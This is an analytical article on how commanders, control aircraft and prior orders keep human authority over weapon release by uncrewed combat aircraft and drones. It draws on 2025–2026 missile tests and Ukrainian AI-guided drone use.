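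A commander who delegates can set limits on who may engage, where, for how long and on what evidence. For example, he could let a ship's captain engage aircraft identified as hostile within 100 kilometres of the ship until midnight, but require him to refer anything on a civil airway. The commander can keep watching the shared picture and can forbid a single engagement or take the authority back, but only if his link to the ship works and someone on his staff notices the problem in time.

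Two kinds of order fall between approving each engagement and giving prior orders. A captain may approve a group at once, such as eight tracks flying in formation, after examining only the leader. He may also approve an engagement on a condition, such as "engage this track if it comes within 30 kilometres". The captain has chosen the target, but software checks whether the condition is met, and nobody weighs what has happened since. The longer the delay and the more tracks an order covers, the more it resembles a prior order.

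### A missile from an uncrewed jet

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A, a collaborative combat aircraft made by Anduril, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital" target, one that existed only as data. It was the first such shot by an American aircraft of this kind.

The Air Force had approached the shot in stages. The aircraft first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check how it handled. They then tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon system, and confirmed in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. An Anduril executive quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) said that, for the shot itself, the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. The command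 therefore had to pass from the operator to the aircraft and then from the aircraft to the missile.

Reports differ on whether the missile was inert. An Air Force spokesperson said it was, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), but The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) notes coloured bands on the missile that normally indicate an explosive warhead and fuel. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Wilsbach, said the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give details, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). There was no real aircraft for the missile's radar to detect, so it was presumably following simulated data.

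The operator's location is also uncertain. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) places the operator on the ground, but the Air Force's release gives no location. In an earlier exercise, Air Force operators used a rugged laptop to task the aircraft in flight, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*, and in October a fighter pilot directed one from the cockpit.

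The release also quotes General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This fits the promise of human control if a person must approve a particular target before the sequence begins, and the parameters govern how the aircraft carries out the order. If the parameters could also define which targets to attack, White would be describing orders given in advance. The sequence Anduril described fits the first reading.

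The test showed that an operator's order could lead to a launch from this aircraft. It did not test identification, because the designers of a simulated target set its identity in advance. The Air Force has not said how long the command took, whether anyone jammed the link, whether the operator could have aborted the attack after launch, or what the aircraft would have done if the link had failed. Turkish and Australian uncrewed jets had already fired at real target drones in December 2025, and the Australian missile successfully engaged its target. These shots tested more of the weapon but not identification, because the identity of a target drone on a closed range is also known in advance.

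Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the second American design, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay in November 2026. The Air Force again stressed that it had first checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely.

### When the link fails or time runs out

Critics object that human approval needs a working link and enough time, and that an opponent will try to take away both. If jamming cuts off the patrol's uncrewed aircraft, the warship cannot use their missiles even though the aircraft are undamaged, which gives an opponent a strong reason to attack the link first.

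Time can run out even when the link works. A radar 25 metres up on the warship's mast can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the sea from about 30 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 100 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in about 33. The patrol took 135 seconds to get from detection to approval. A practised crew would be much faster against an obvious missile, but 33 seconds leave little time for advice and a second look.

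Large numbers cause a similar problem. The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready collaborative combat aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 overall, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. If only 30 of them each nominated one track a minute, and each approval took 30 seconds, the force would need 15 people doing nothing but approving or refusing. Fewer people would have to decide faster or let nominations wait. Faster approval undermines the argument from judgement, since a captain with three seconds can hardly weigh harm to civilians. (Whether people catch errors even when they have time is a matter for experiments.)

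Supporters of human approval reply that a platform without approval should not fire. The Air Force's rule implies this, because an aircraft that nobody can reach has no operator to make the decision. The reply is strongest when the contact's identity is uncertain. In the earlier example with civil traffic, aircraft that lost their link and fired at every silent contact would attack about 62 harmless aircraft to stop 10 attackers. If the aircraft hold fire, the warship can still defend itself with its own weapons, because its crew does not need the link to use them.

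The reply is weaker if an officer has already identified the contact as hostile and the link fails just before the captain approves the shot. Holding fire then gives up a shot the captain would probably have ordered. If the link fails after the approval arrives but before release, the aircraft has to treat the approval as either still valid or out of date. A force could let approvals expire after, say, 20 seconds, during which the contact flies 5 kilometres. If the link fails after launch, nobody can abort the attack. The missile could be designed to destroy itself when it loses the signal, but then jamming could also save a real attacker.

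The ICRC itself does not insist that a human approve each shot at an incoming missile. Gisel notes that warships have long had defences that respond to threats automatically, while the crew oversees the system without approving each strike. He considers the risks relatively limited when such defences are used on the high seas against missiles with identifiable signatures. The patrol's contact has no such signature and is flying at the speed of an airliner, and the captain still has minutes to identify it.

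## The case for giving the decision to a control aircraft

Supporters of giving engagement authority to the crew of a control aircraft argue that the crew can stay in contact with the uncrewed aircraft, has a wide view of the fight, and can use human judgement about things the track doesn't contain. The link between a warship and its uncrewed aircraft may be more than 100 kilometres long. If the person who approves the shot is instead in an aircraft 50 kilometres behind the uncrewed ones, the link is shorter and harder for an opponent to break.

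Some air battle managers, the officers who direct fighters from consoles aboard radar aircraft, support giving the decision to a control aircraft, and the Royal Australian Air Force has tested the arrangement with a live missile. It also fits the US Air Force's doctrine of central control with execution at the lowest possible level, because a senior commander can set the limits and leave individual decisions to the control aircraft.

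Much of the advantage comes from height. An antenna 25 metres up on the warship's mast has a line of sight of about 90 kilometres to an aircraft flying at 300 metres. From a control aircraft at 10,000 metres, that distance is about 480 kilometres. Being closer also helps, because a signal sent from 50 kilometres away arrives four times as strong as the same signal sent from 100.

A higher radar also gives more warning. The warship's radar detects a low-flying missile travelling at 300 metres a second only about 100 seconds before it arrives. A radar at 10,000 metres has a horizon of more than 400 kilometres for the same missile. A small missile is hard to pick out against the sea at such distances, but detecting it 150 kilometres from the ship would still give the defenders 500 seconds.

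In the patrol example, jamming cuts the warship off from the uncrewed aircraft one minute after the first detection. If the warship can still reach the control aircraft, its crew can pass on the captain's order. Otherwise, the crew has 125 seconds to decide before it is too late to stop the contact 20 kilometres from the ship. It can make that decision only if the captain delegated engagement authority before the link failed. He could do so outright, or on the condition that the crew has not heard from him for 20 seconds. The condition keeps the decision with him longer but uses up 20 of the crew's 125 seconds.

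A wide view can still be wrong, as the F-14 crews found in 1978. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq while the crew of a radar aircraft was responsible for controlling the area.

### A radar aircraft or a fighter

The E-7A Wedgetail, which Australia flies, is an airliner-sized jet with a large radar on its back and several operators at consoles in the cabin. One operator can identify a contact while another directs uncrewed aircraft and a third watches everything else. The F-22 Raptor is a single-seat stealth fighter. Its pilot is usually closer to the contact and may see it, but has to fly and defend the fighter while deciding what the uncrewed aircraft should do.

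Collaborative combat aircraft are meant to take their orders mainly from the fighters or bombers they accompany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the US Air Force plans to begin with the F-22, its "threshold platform" for the programme. The Air Force is considering other fighters for later.

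The F-22 is an awkward first choice for a control aircraft, though. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* notes that it has older communications equipment than the F-35 and very strictly limits its radio and radar emissions to avoid detection. These limits have made it hard for the F-22 to communicate fully with other crewed aircraft. Every command to an uncrewed aircraft is another transmission, so a pilot directing uncrewed wingmen may have to choose between controlling them and staying hidden.

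### The missile shot at Woomera

On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, shot down a jet-powered Phoenix target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. It used an AIM-120, the same type of missile that the American YFQ-44A fired at a simulated target seven months later. The December release from Boeing (2025) and the remarks of Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the Australian air force, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025) give the following sequence:

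1. The MQ-28, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet, a two-seat fighter, took off from separate locations.
2. Once they were in the air, an operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, which Boeing describes as oversight of safety and of the engagement.
3. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 to provide sensor coverage. It identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the targeting data.
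4. The target was then the subject of a handoff to the E-7, in Chappell's words a "target designated handoff".
5. The MQ-28 adjusted its position.
6. The E-7A's custodian "provided the command authorities for the MQ-28 to deploy, engage and fire", and the missile destroyed the target.

The Super Hornet's crew was closest to the MQ-28 and had found the target, but the decision belonged to someone in the E-7A. This gave a second crew the chance to catch a mistake before the missile was fired. But the second crew relied at least partly on the first crew's data. If the Super Hornet had tracked the wrong aircraft, the E-7A operator would have needed other information to notice, such as the E-7A's own radar or a list of flights in the area.

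The sources disagree about how much the MQ-28 contributed to finding the target. Boeing credits the Super Hornet with identifying and tracking it. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits both aircraft but adds that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could have done this alone. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reports that the photographs do not show the infrared search sensor that some MQ-28s carry in the nose, but do show a radome, a cover that could house a radar. It says the E-7A or the Super Hornet may have supplied the target data.

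Boeing and the Australian government have not released the full control scheme, the data links, or the chain of sensors in the last moments before launch, according to Defense-Aerospace (2025). Boeing's account also gives no times or distances, so it is unclear whether the operator had ten seconds or several minutes to decide.

### What the word "autonomous" covered

Boeing called the shot an "autonomous weapon engagement", but in Chappell's account a person aboard the E-7A gave permission to fire. Both descriptions can be correct, because "autonomous" fits only the MQ-28's job, which was to carry out the engagement. The Super Hornet supplied the track and the identification, and the E-7A operator had engagement authority.

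Australia's defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, used the word "autonomous" in a similarly narrow sense at the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025), three months before the shot. He contrasted the MQ-28 with a typical drone, which an operator pilots constantly. By that standard, an aircraft is autonomous if it can fly to a new position without someone steering it, even if it is not allowed to choose a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the MQ-28 "semi-autonomous", which better describes the arrangement at Woomera.

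The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) suggests that the MQ-28 served as a release platform, launching a missile using data and guidance from the other two aircraft. If so, the test provides much evidence about the links and the chain of command but little about how well the MQ-28 can fight with its own sensors.

### What operators and pilots have commanded

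Before the missile shot, the Australians had tested whether one person could direct several aircraft. In a trial that Boeing (2025) announced in June, a single E-7A operator controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a third, virtual one. Janes quotes the Australian defence department as saying they flew "a mission against an airborne target". The Aviationist says the target was simulated.

In the United States, the crews of other aircraft had already controlled an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, earlier in 2025, according to The Aviationist. The first flights with an F-22 used the MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet from General Atomics, as a stand-in for the new aircraft. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed one over Nevada with a cockpit tablet. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22 and led the work, described the controls as "simple and intuitive". But a General Atomics vice president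 admitted that it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026).

The second flight, in February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, used government software on the F-22 and a new pilot interface instead of the tablet. The pilot could move the MQ-20's waypoints, send it on patrol and order it to engage simulated airborne threats, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) and AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026).

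That summer, crewed fighters flew beside both American collaborative combat aircraft without controlling them, D'Urso reports. An F-22 pilot first took control of one, a YFQ-44A, in early October. He acted as what the Air Force calls an airborne "quarterback" and gave the aircraft "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The aircraft's software turned these directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the tasks or details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

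| Trial | Who gave the commands | Uncrewed aircraft | Commands | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | One E-7A operator | Two MQ-28s and one digital aircraft | A mission against an airborne target | The third aircraft and, according to The Aviationist, the target |
| December 2025 | An E-7A operator | One MQ-28 | Permission to engage and fire | None reported; the target was a real drone |
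| February 2026 | An F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Waypoints, patrols and engagements | The engagements |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | High-level directives | The combat tasks |

So far, a radar aircraft's operator has authorised one real shot, and the two F-22 flights of 2026 each involved one uncrewed aircraft and simulated combat. Conroy wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, so four Super Hornets would bring at least 12. The June trial, in which one of the three uncrewed aircraft was digital, suggests that each E-7A operator could handle three. If so, controlling 12 would take the full attention of four operators. An F-22 pilot with three uncrewed wingmen would have nobody to share the work with.

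High-level commands are the usual answer to the objection that a single pilot is too busy. Telling an aircraft to patrol an area takes far less attention than steering it. But the software has to fill in whatever details the pilot leaves out. General Atomics' president praised the February flight for showing that the MQ-20 could use its own sensors to "make independent decisions". Those decisions may concern only the route to the next waypoint. But if the software also decides which contacts to show the pilot first, it narrows his choices, just as a nomination can narrow the captain's.

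### Passing control from one crew to another

A control aircraft eventually runs low on fuel, so control of the uncrewed aircraft has to pass to another crew. The Woomera shot included a handover, since the E-7A operator took custodianship of the MQ-28 only after it was in the air. Boeing does not say who was responsible for it before then.

To take over an uncrewed aircraft safely, a new crew needs a working radio, the same tracks under the same numbers, the limits that apply to the mission and a list of any engagements already under way. The aircraft must then accept commands from the new crew and reject any later ones from the old crew. If the old crew approves an engagement and hands over the aircraft five seconds later, before it fires, the aircraft could treat the approval as still valid, although the people now responsible for it have never looked at the target. It could instead ask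 the new crew to confirm, which delays the shot.

Control of the aircraft and engagement authority can also be assigned separately. An E-7A crew might let a fighter pilot direct an uncrewed aircraft's movements but keep the authority to approve its shots. The pilot then has one less decision to make, but the shot depends on the link to the E-7A as well as the link to the fighter.

For any crew to take over any aircraft, the software on both sides must use the same commands. The US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns, is meant to help. It separates mission software from the aircraft it runs on, so a company can write software for another company's aircraft, and the Air Force can replace the software without buying a new aircraft. The Air Force Test Center describes the aim as quickly integrating the best technology "from any vendor".

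In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had validated the architecture with RTX Collins software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI software on Anduril's YFQ-44A. The YFQ-42A then carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times. AviationPros reported that Shield AI's software had not yet flown on the YFQ-44A by mid-February.

These tests show that software can move between aircraft, but not that crews can hand over control. Two programs may accept the same order to investigate a contact, but one might approach to within 10 kilometres and the other stop at 40. A crew that takes over an aircraft with unfamiliar software could misjudge what the aircraft will do next. Common messages make a handover possible, but the crew also has to train with each program.

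Allies face the same difficulty. Australia has signed a memorandum with the United States on a common architecture for collaborative combat aircraft, and Chappell said at Woomera that the MQ-28 would be "completely interchangeable" with US and other partner aircraft. Public evidence does not yet show this. ExecutiveGov's *Boeing Books $2B Air Force Deal on F-15EX Lot 7 Aircraft* reports that American F-15EX fighters flew alongside an MQ-28 in a western Pacific exercise in June 2026, but does not say who controlled the MQ-28. Newdick's *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies To Join* (2026) reports that American air force staff in Europe are working on how a wide mix of allied aircraft could operate together.

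Even with perfect technical compatibility, an operator on an Australian E-7A who took over an American uncrewed aircraft might be able to send it a valid command to fire without having the right to do so. The two governments would have to agree beforehand which country's rules applied and whether either could veto a shot.

### A large aircraft that others want to shoot down

The most serious objection to the E-7A is that it is a large target that flies like an airliner, and an opponent can detect its radar from far away. Shooting it down would remove part of the picture and the person with engagement authority at the same time. If it were directing 12 uncrewed aircraft, all 12 would lose their director. A force can prepare for this by naming successors before the mission, perhaps a second radar aircraft and then the leading fighter pilot, but a successor would have to take over during combat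 with part of the picture missing.

The E-7A can protect itself by staying back, and from 10,000 metres it still has a line of sight to aircraft hundreds of kilometres away. But a signal from 300 kilometres arrives with one thirty-sixth of the strength of one from 50 kilometres, which makes it easier to jam. The case for the control aircraft rests partly on a short link, so the case weakens as the aircraft moves back. A fighter further forward could relay the commands, or its pilot could take over engagement authority, with fewer people to help. An opponent who gets close enough or has enough power can jam a short link too. The uncrewed aircraft would then be as cut off as if they had depended on the warship, and could only hold fire or act on prior orders.

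In 2025, the Pentagon proposed to cancel the American E-7 programme, citing higher costs and the danger to the aircraft from modern air defences. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee put money for the E-7 back into its fiscal 2027 defence bill after Pentagon leaders signalled that they now wanted to continue the programme, according to Insinna (2026), in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*.

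The White House budget office also wanted to move about $1.5 billion to the E-7 programme from a classified Air Force account and from the Navy's account for its own radar aircraft, the E-2D Hawkeye. The House accepted the Air Force transfer but blocked the Navy one (Novelly, 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*; Scanlon, 2026, *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye*). In August, the Air Force asked companies what training devices they could supply for its future E-7s (Singsit, 2026, *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers*).

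The programme is therefore still active, but its funding for the new fiscal year is not settled. In mid-November, the government was still running on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December, and the Senate's defence bill was only a committee proposal, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* also reports that the same Senate bill would add $2 billion to develop satellites that track aircraft. These satellites could do some of the E-7's radar work without endangering a crew, but they would carry no operators. Operators on the ground would have to send commands over the long links that the control aircraft was supposed to make unnecessary. If fighter pilots made the decisions instead, they would have a wider picture than their own sensors provide, but each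 would have to study it alone.

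## The case for letting platforms act on prior orders when the link fails

A warship's captain or a control aircraft's crew can control a weapon only while their orders reach it. Supporters of prior orders expect an opponent to jam every link it can, including the short ones. They add that some threats arrive within seconds, before anyone could answer a request for permission. If uncrewed aircraft always stop fighting when they lose contact, an opponent can beat them by jamming alone. Supporters therefore want people to use the time before a mission to think, consult lawyers and decide what a platform may do once it is cut off.

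The US military has begun to plan for weapons with this much independence. In April 2026, it revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished document, reported in June that a new chapter envisions a change from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, US forces may have "to adopt completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future war and opponents' progress in AI.

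A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This does not necessarily contradict the chapter, since the official described present practice and the chapter is about the future. But the reply does not define which decisions are critical. Elsewhere, the doctrine is more cautious. It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and of relying on AI without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war.

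Human monitoring also needs a link, so someone has to decide in advance whether a supervised system stops or continues when jamming cuts that link.

The argument from jamming comes mostly from Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the continuous link to an operator the critical weakness shared by today's uncrewed systems. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. Without AI guidance, he says, "we simply could not hit it".

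Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make such guidance systems, goes further in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). He argues that Ukraine has lost if Russia uses AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defence, because machines decide in microseconds and human control takes minutes, hours or even days. But Azhnyuk sells the technology, and he compares a single calculation with the slowest chain of command, when a pilot watching live video needs only seconds to pick a target.

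Links also fail without enemy interference. The Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, but its antenna can lose the satellites in a steep dive just before impact, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. In November 2026, speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, hampered Ukrainian crews who intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission using the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

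Jamming does not always require more autonomy, however. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Much of that force has therefore responded to jamming by improving the link, which keeps the pilot in control. A cable would not work for a jet manoeuvring a hundred kilometres from its ship, so the argument for prior orders is stronger for the patrol's aircraft than for small drones near a front line.

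Speed and jamming also justify different permissions. A missile 33 seconds away may justify automatic fire from the ship's own weapons, which need no radio link, whereas jamming can cut off an aircraft whose contact is still minutes away. In the patrol's encounter, a human has enough time to decide, and only jamming prevents it.

### What a cut-off platform can do

| Behaviour on lost link | What the platform does | Main weakness |
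|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies or sails home along a planned route | It abandons its task and may approach its own side's air defences without being able to answer them |
| Hold | Circles in a set area and waits for the link | It burns fuel and stays out of the fight for as long as the jamming lasts |
| Continue sensing | Keeps tracking contacts and reports them when the link returns | Nobody else can use its tracks in the meantime |
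| Complete an attack | Follows and strikes an object that a person has already chosen | It may lose that object and follow another |
| Choose a target | Searches for objects that fit a description and attacks one | It may attack something that no person has looked at |

A platform can combine these behaviours, for example by sensing for five minutes and then returning. The first three involve no weapons, so the dispute is about the other two.

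Completing an attack is different in kind from choosing a target, even if the aircraft uses the same sensors, computer and missile for both. Software completes an attack when a person has examined a particular vehicle or track and decided to strike it, and the software only has to find that object again. If people have approved only a description, the software chooses the target by deciding which objects match, and no person has checked whether, for example, there is an airliner behind the one it selects. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses a similar test. It covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as CSIS quotes it. The policy has also included a rule on lost communications.

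A weapon's equipment may not show whether it will operate fully autonomously or semi-autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. For these weapons, prior orders are in effect a setting that determines which mode they use.

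Delay makes the difference between the two less clear. Azhnyuk's guidance module takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds, so the pilot's decision is still recent. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and a cheap attack drone then used the pictures to find it. The method could extend the autonomous part of an attack to 100 kilometres or more. During the test, light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself and reached the car. A person had chosen the car, but in a real attack someone else might have been driving it by then.

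Software may also have to interpret the pilot's choice. Pavlov and Hunder report for Reuters that Mex's system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. Mex says that if he sets a point 2 or 3 kilometres away from a car during the approach, the system adjusts to the car. With two cars on the road, it could pick the one he did not mean.

### How prior orders set limits

Prior orders can limit what a platform may fire at, where, when and how often. The table shows how an invented set of orders would apply to the patrol's uncrewed aircraft. As before, the warship's link fails one minute after detection, but this time the uncrewed aircraft have also lost the control aircraft.

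| Limit | What the orders permit | The contact |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A fixed zone 20 to 60 km ahead of the warship, clear of the civil airway | Inside the zone from 1:00 to 3:40 |
| Time | From 20 seconds after the link fails, for ten minutes | Permission runs from 1:20 to 11:20 |
| Target type | An aircraft that an officer identified as hostile in the last three minutes, tracked without a break since | No officer has identified it |
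| Number of shots | One missile at any track and two in total per aircraft | Does not arise |

The contact meets the limits on area and time but not on target type, so the uncrewed aircraft track it and hold their fire, leaving the warship to deal with it alone.

Now suppose an officer identified the contact as hostile at 0:50, ten seconds before the link failed. The missile takes 30 seconds to reach its target and has to hit by 3:40, so one of the aircraft may launch between 1:20 and 3:10. This case lies between completing an attack and choosing a target, because an officer has judged this contact hostile but nobody has ordered the shot. The permission also depends on an unbroken track. If the aircraft's radar loses the contact for ten seconds, the contact flies 2.5 kilometres unobserved, and the next echo could come from a different aircraft.

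If the orders had described the target more broadly, as anything that approached the ship faster than 200 metres a second without answering the coded radio question, they would have allowed fire at the unidentified contact and also at an airliner that had strayed from its route. The description largely determines how likely a wrong shot is, and the other limits determine how much damage a bad description can do.

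Even those limits are weaker than they look. An aircraft can respect an area only if it knows where it is, and jamming often affects satellite navigation too. If its estimated position is off by 5 kilometres, the zone shifts by 5 kilometres, perhaps onto the airway. The ship moves as well, about 6 kilometres in ten minutes at 20 knots. A limit of two missiles per aircraft still allows 80 shots from a force of 40, and if all 40 run the same faulty software, they may all make the same mistake. (Cut-off aircraft cannot count one another's shots, which is part of the wider problem of coordination without a link.)

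Orders should also expire, most simply after a set time. Suppose an event that would change a commander's mind, such as a ceasefire or a diverted airliner, happens on average once every five hours. The chance of such an event is about 3% during a ten-minute permission but about 45% during a three-hour mission. A permission can also end when the aircraft loses track of its target, fires its last permitted shot or regains the link. The aircraft should then hold or return. When the link comes back, it should report what it has done and wait for new instructions, because people may have changed their minds while it was out of contact.

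The 20-second wait at the start prevents a brief radio fade from releasing a weapon, but it would use up most of the 33 seconds that a fast missile leaves. If permission begins when the link fails, an opponent who can jam the link can decide when it begins, however long the wait is. That is a reason to allow platforms less after a lost link than a human operator could approve, and to test the orders against what an opponent might do as well as accidental failures.

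### Automatic modes on ships and at missile batteries

Armed forces already use weapons that fire under rules set in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on warships, the Patriot air defence system, and the Harpy, a munition that circles and searches for radars. Each can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

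In an automatic mode, the crew decides when to switch the system on and sets the conditions for firing on a contact, such as its speed, height and direction. The computer fires on any track that meets these conditions, while the crew watches and can stop it. Aegis and Patriot rely on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle specify in advance what the system will do with any input. This is harder with a neural network that has learned to recognise vehicles from thousands of pictures. Predictable rules still give wrong results when the track is wrong, as Patriot's errors in 2003 showed.

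These systems show that forces let weapons act on prior orders when an attack leaves only seconds to respond. They are a weaker precedent for the patrol's uncrewed aircraft. A ship's crew is beside the weapon and can switch it off without a radio link, but nobody can supervise an aircraft that has lost its link.

### Drones that finish their attacks alone

The largest body of public evidence comes from small attack drones in Ukraine. The pilot marks an object on the screen, software stores its appearance, and the drone keeps steering towards it if the video or command link fails. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both sides have worked on this kind of image recognition since at least mid-2023, Ukraine partly because its drones were losing their signal before reaching their targets.

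One attack near the Russian border shows the advantage of a drone that can finish its attack after losing its link. Russian jamming had stopped two ordinary drones aimed at a drone team hiding in abandoned warehouses. The third was a Bumblebee, made by a company run by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Its pilot selected the target, pressed a button and then lost contact during the approach, but the drone still hit the building. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which relays the *New York Times* account of the attack, leaves open whether the strike hit any soldiers. The maker says Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

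It is hard to establish how common such attacks have become. The Christian Science Monitor reported that only a small proportion of Ukraine's drones used the technology in late 2024. A year later, Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones, while each side was making several million drones a year. Azhnyuk predicted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* that most drones at the front would have something similar within six to nine months. By July 2026, the newsletter Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* was describing waves of autonomous attacks on Russian supply lines, though the "everywhere" in its headline is not a measurement.

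*Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (Oliynyk, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence minister claimed over 800,000 confirmed drone hits between January and late June. The total covers every kind of drone, so it does not show how many finished an attack without their pilots.

The reported gains in accuracy are large. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% in preliminary results with his products. At those rates, hitting 100 targets takes 125 drones instead of 500. Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from 30–50% to around 80% for AI-guided drones in general. In tests of Azhnyuk's module, the first ten launches all hit, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield*. That is a small sample, since a system that hits three times out of four would hit ten in a row about once in 18 attempts.

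The drones probably hit more often, since the mechanism is simple and several units and manufacturers report the improvement. Its size is less certain because some of the figures come from a seller and the conditions are unclear. All of these rates measure how often a drone reached the object it was aimed at, not whether that object was the right one.

Interceptor drones are closer to the patrol's task. In June 2026, the defence minister announced a system that automates 95% of an interception, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone. It had passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region. Diena.lt's *Ukraina giriasi nauja antidronų sistema* reports that the operator still watches the targets, picks one and permits the attack. The remaining 5% therefore includes the decision in dispute.

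### Drones that choose for themselves

Evidence about drones that choose their own targets is thinner and less consistent. CSIS concludes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* that an operator can give such a drone a direction and the appearance of a warehouse, and it will attack the first one it finds. Russian forces used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. A drone can recognise a petrol station without being able to determine whether an army uses it or who is filling up there.

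Accounts of the Hornet differ. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that people remain closely involved in all the systems now in use, especially in choosing the target (reported by El HuffPost). Perhaps the software finds vehicles and an operator confirms them over Starlink while the link works. If so, a Hornet's orders for a lost link determine whether it may still attack without an operator.

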